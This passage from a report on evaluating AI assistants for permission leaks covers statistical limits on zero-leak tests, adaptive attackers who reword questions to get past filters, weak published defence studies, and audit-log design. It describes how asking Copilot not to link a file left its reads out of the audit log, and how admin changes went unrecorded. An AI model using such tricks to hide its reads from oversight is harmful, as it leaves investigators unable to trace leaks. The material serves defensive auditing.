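20,000 × 0.003 = 60 leaks a day.

The true number may well be zero, but the test can't rule out 60 leaks a day. With *n* clean queries, the upper limit on the leak rate is roughly 3/*n*, so the testers would need about 60,000 clean queries to lower the limit to one leak a day. At 99% confidence the limit is about 4.6/*n*, so 1,000 clean queries can't rule out 92 leaks a day.

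Medical researchers use the same rule when no one in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the detection methods were before relying on a count of zero. For an assistant, if the testers read only the answers and their program catches 51.8% of leaks, 1,000 clean results are consistent with a true leak rate of about 0.58%, or about 116 leaks a day.

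The rule also applies to the simulation by Budigi and Sirigiri, in which 0.2% of 1,000 queries leaked with a faulty application filter and none leaked with the single PostgreSQL query. A system with a true leak rate of 0.2% would still produce no leaks in 1,000 independent queries about 13.5% of the time, so finding none is weak evidence that the single-query design is safer.

Questions about the same folder may not be independent tests. If testers ask 20 questions about each of 50 folders, and each folder's permissions are either right for all 20 or wrong for all 20, they have run only 50 independent tests. Even if every test passes, up to 5.8% of such folders could still have the wrong permissions.

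#### Attackers who choose their questions

The limit of 0.3% applies only to questions like those in the sample, and an attacker doesn't choose questions at random. Suppose that one ordinary question in a million is worded in a way that gets past the check. A sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of including it. At 20,000 questions a day, the staff would cause a leak about once every 50 days, but an attacker who knows the wording could cause one every time they used it.

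Asking more random questions won't solve this. The plant needs testers who deliberately try to extract protected facts from the assistant, and it should report how many they recover within a fixed number of questions. That limit should be high, because the attacker in the wording-filter test recovered very little until the third question. Even with a high limit, the result depends on the testers' skill. An outside team failing for a month is much stronger evidence that the assistant is secure than two engineers failing for an afternoon.

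### What published success rates are worth

Published research rarely tests the attacker an institution should worry about most, an employee with a login and plenty of time. An October 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues examined 118 studies of ways to protect retrieval systems. Only 16 modelled an authorized user, and only 11 let the attacker ask repeated questions and adapt them to the replies. Fifty-one allowed a single query, and 25 allowed no interactive questions.

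Yet 108 of the 118 studies (92%) reported that their method improved protection. Nine reported mixed effects, and one found that its method made protection worse. The 92% doesn't measure how often a defence stops a leak. Researchers nearly always tested their own defences against attacks they had set up themselves, and only one study met the survey's standard for independent evaluation. The survey found serious weaknesses in how 72 studies treated uncertainty, such as reporting a single figure without a confidence interval or repeated runs.

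The test documents were also often unsuitable. The three most popular collections consist of public questions and web or encyclopedia text, and the most common sensitive collection, emails from the energy company Enron, appeared in only 12 studies. A low leak rate on an encyclopedia may only mean that it contained no secrets.

These weaknesses matter less for some controls than for others. An adaptive attacker recovered protected information in three of the eight studies that measured copying of protected wording, but in only one of the 26 that measured whether a system blocked access. Part of that gap may exist because fewer of the access studies tried such an attack, but a fixed permission check also gives the attacker less to exploit. An institution can reasonably expect a published result for a permission filter to apply to its own system if its permission records are correct. It should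 treat a published result for a wording filter or a model's refusals as a best case until its own testers have tried to get around that control.

### What a useful log records

A test covers only the days it runs, so the institution also needs a log. After a suspected leak, an investigator will want to know who asked, what the model read and who received the answer. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot's audit log shows roughly how much a commercial system records.

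| Entry | Why an investigator needs it | What Copilot's log holds |
|---|---|---|
| User and time | To check what the person was allowed to read at that moment | Both |
| Query | To see what the person wanted | An identifier for the message |
| Documents retrieved | To establish what entered the context | Name, location, sensitivity label and type of access |
| Documents refused | To spot repeated attempts and wrongly blocked work | The policy and a failure status, if a policy blocked access |
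| Answer | To see what the person learned | An identifier for the message |
| Recipients | To find everyone else who learned it | No separate field, though there may be an identifier for a Teams chat or meeting |

The log also has markers for suspected prompt injection in a document and for attempts by the user to get around the model's safeguards. An investigator who has only the message identifiers still needs the text of the messages. For custom assistants built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft offers a separate tool that "attempts to retrieve the chat text". The institution should check that this text will still exist when an investigation starts.

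An agent's log has to include the queries the model wrote as well as the user's question. It should also list every document that entered the context, even if the answer doesn't cite it. Otherwise an investigator can't tell that the agent read a security plan while answering a question about a valve.

Refused documents are hard to record with early filtering because the software never produces a list of them. Late filtering does produce a list, but saving it puts the titles of forbidden documents in the log. A reasonable compromise is to record a refusal when someone asks for a particular file by name or when an agent tries to open one. For ordinary searches, the log can record the user's groups instead, so an investigator can later work out what the filter would have excluded.

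### The file reads that Copilot left out

A log can also omit files that an assistant has read. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, the technology chief of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording that it had read it. His account, published by the company as *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, explains that anyone could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file. It also happened by chance. Korman came across the flaw while testing his company's own software, which relied on the log.

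An employee about to join a competitor could have had Copilot summarise hundreds of files they were allowed to read without leaving a trace in the log. A company that investigated afterwards might have concluded that no one had read them. Nothing in this account suggests that Copilot opened files the user had no right to read.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and completed its fix on 17 August. It didn't give the flaw a public vulnerability number, because customers had nothing to install, and it told Korman it had no plans to notify them. According to heise's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury of Zenity had already demonstrated the problem at a security conference in August 2024, so the gap lasted at least a year. Korman thinks any organisation that used Copilot before the fix probably has an incomplete log. That is plausible, since he found the gap by accident, but neither he nor Microsoft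 has published a count of the missing entries.

Microsoft's decision not to tell customers is hard to defend. Customers had nothing to install, but they may have relied on the old log in an investigation or court case, and they needed to know that finding no entry in it proved little.

Researchers at Datadog, a monitoring company, found a similar gap in the records of administrators' actions. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes how they created an assistant, changed its login and logging settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours for the records to arrive, then compared the log with Microsoft's list of the actions it should contain and found four types missing. Someone with editing rights could have opened the assistant to anonymous users and turned off its conversation log without leaving a record of either change.

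Microsoft had fixed all four by early October 2025, but in later tests two of them appeared only occasionally or not at all. In March 2026 its engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem.

An institution can check its own log in the same way. Testers use account A to read 300 dummy documents through the assistant, varying their requests and including some for a summary without links, and then look for 300 entries in the log. Even if all 300 are there, the log could still miss up to 1% of reads. The testers should repeat the test regularly, because a supplier can change a cloud service without the customer installing anything.

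### The log is an archive too

In a complete log, the entry for the inspector's question about Daniel Rowe would contain the question, the names of the three records, and an answer suggesting that Rowe is an informant. The force may have kept the expense entry, the room booking and the case note in separate systems, but the log puts the conclusion in one place. If the IT department can read the log, its staff can learn that Rowe may be an informant, which the force tried to keep from a detective inspector.

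A log is sensitive even without the answers, because an investigator's questions reveal whom the police suspect. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview*, the published format of its Copilot log, marks file names, file identifiers and site addresses as personal information.

The 46.5 million chat messages that CodeWall said it could reach at McKinsey were a store of this kind. According to NHIMG, CodeWall said the messages were in plain text. Outside model providers can also hold copies. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, November 2026) reported that a security incident at Fireworks AI had exposed some conversations with the assistant in Notion, a program for shared notes and documents. An institution that relies on an outside model therefore has to secure its own log and ask what the provider keeps.

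An institution can limit the damage by splitting the log. The main part records the user, the time and the document identifiers, which is enough to spot someone reading unusual files. A second part holds the questions and answers, and only a few investigators can open it, for a recorded reason. The indexing software must skip both parts, or the assistant may answer one employee's question from a record of another's. Each stored answer also needs protection at least as strict as that of its most restricted source. When the institution deletes a document, it has to decide whether to delete the stored answers that quote it. Keeping them helps investigators but preserves some of the deleted text.

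### What the incident record leaves out

Outsiders know little about how often these assistants fail. A leak enters the public record only if somebody recognises it as a leak and reports it. An employee who receives a file they shouldn't have access to may assume they were meant to see it, and one who was looking for it will keep quiet.

Some institutions don't keep track of errors in AI output. In April 2026 somebody asked Avon and Somerset Police how many times its officers or staff had found errors in the output of generative AI tools. The force's reply, *Policies and training on the use of Generative AI Tools* (2026), states that it has no central record of such errors and no central system for finding them. The force tells users to check the output themselves. Nobody had audited or reviewed the tools, training was not mandatory, and the force did not record how many people had completed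 it.

The question was about factual errors, so the reply doesn't show whether the force records information that reaches the wrong person. But a force that doesn't count mistakes its officers can see is unlikely to have a good count of leaks, which they may not recognise. The force also withheld its full list of AI tools, partly because the list could add to a "mosaic effect" when combined with information from other forces. It may be right about that risk, but without the list outsiders can't check which systems the reply covers.

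The best-known British police case involving Copilot concerns accuracy rather than permissions. West Midlands Police helped to justify banning Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a match in Birmingham, partly by citing an earlier match between the club and West Ham that never took place. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reported that the chief constable, Craig Guildford, admitted to MPs in January 2026 that the claim came from Copilot. According to Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full*, the fictitious match went into a police report without further checks.

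This case is relevant here because the force's leadership didn't know which tool its staff had used. No restricted document reached anyone, and a perfect permission filter would have made no difference. Guildford had earlier told MPs that the mistake came from "one individual doing one Google search", as quoted by Steerpike, the *Spectator*'s political diarist. He said he had honestly believed this, based on the advice he had received. If the force had kept a log of Copilot searches and checked it, it could have corrected that advice before he gave evidence. The error came to light because the ban was a national controversy, and a similar mistake in a routine burglary report might never have been noticed.

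Public databases of AI incidents collect such cases but can't show how often they occur. The AI Incident Database lists both the West Midlands error, a false statement in a police report, and the audit-log flaw, a software fault with no known victim. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* also classes the flaw as an incident, while acknowledging that no specific harm was described. Counting entries would therefore mix actual and potential harm.

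The summaries can also sound more certain than the evidence behind them. OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026), which carries an "AI generated" label, states that no client data was compromised, which goes further than McKinsey's own statement. The summary also presents CodeWall's claim about the number of messages as fact.

Better figures would have to come from the institutions. For each confirmed leak, a force could record which document reached whom, how someone discovered the leak and how long the fault had lasted. It would also need to count the questions staff asked in that time, because three leaks in a month would be a much higher rate if staff had asked 2,000 questions than if they had asked 600,000.
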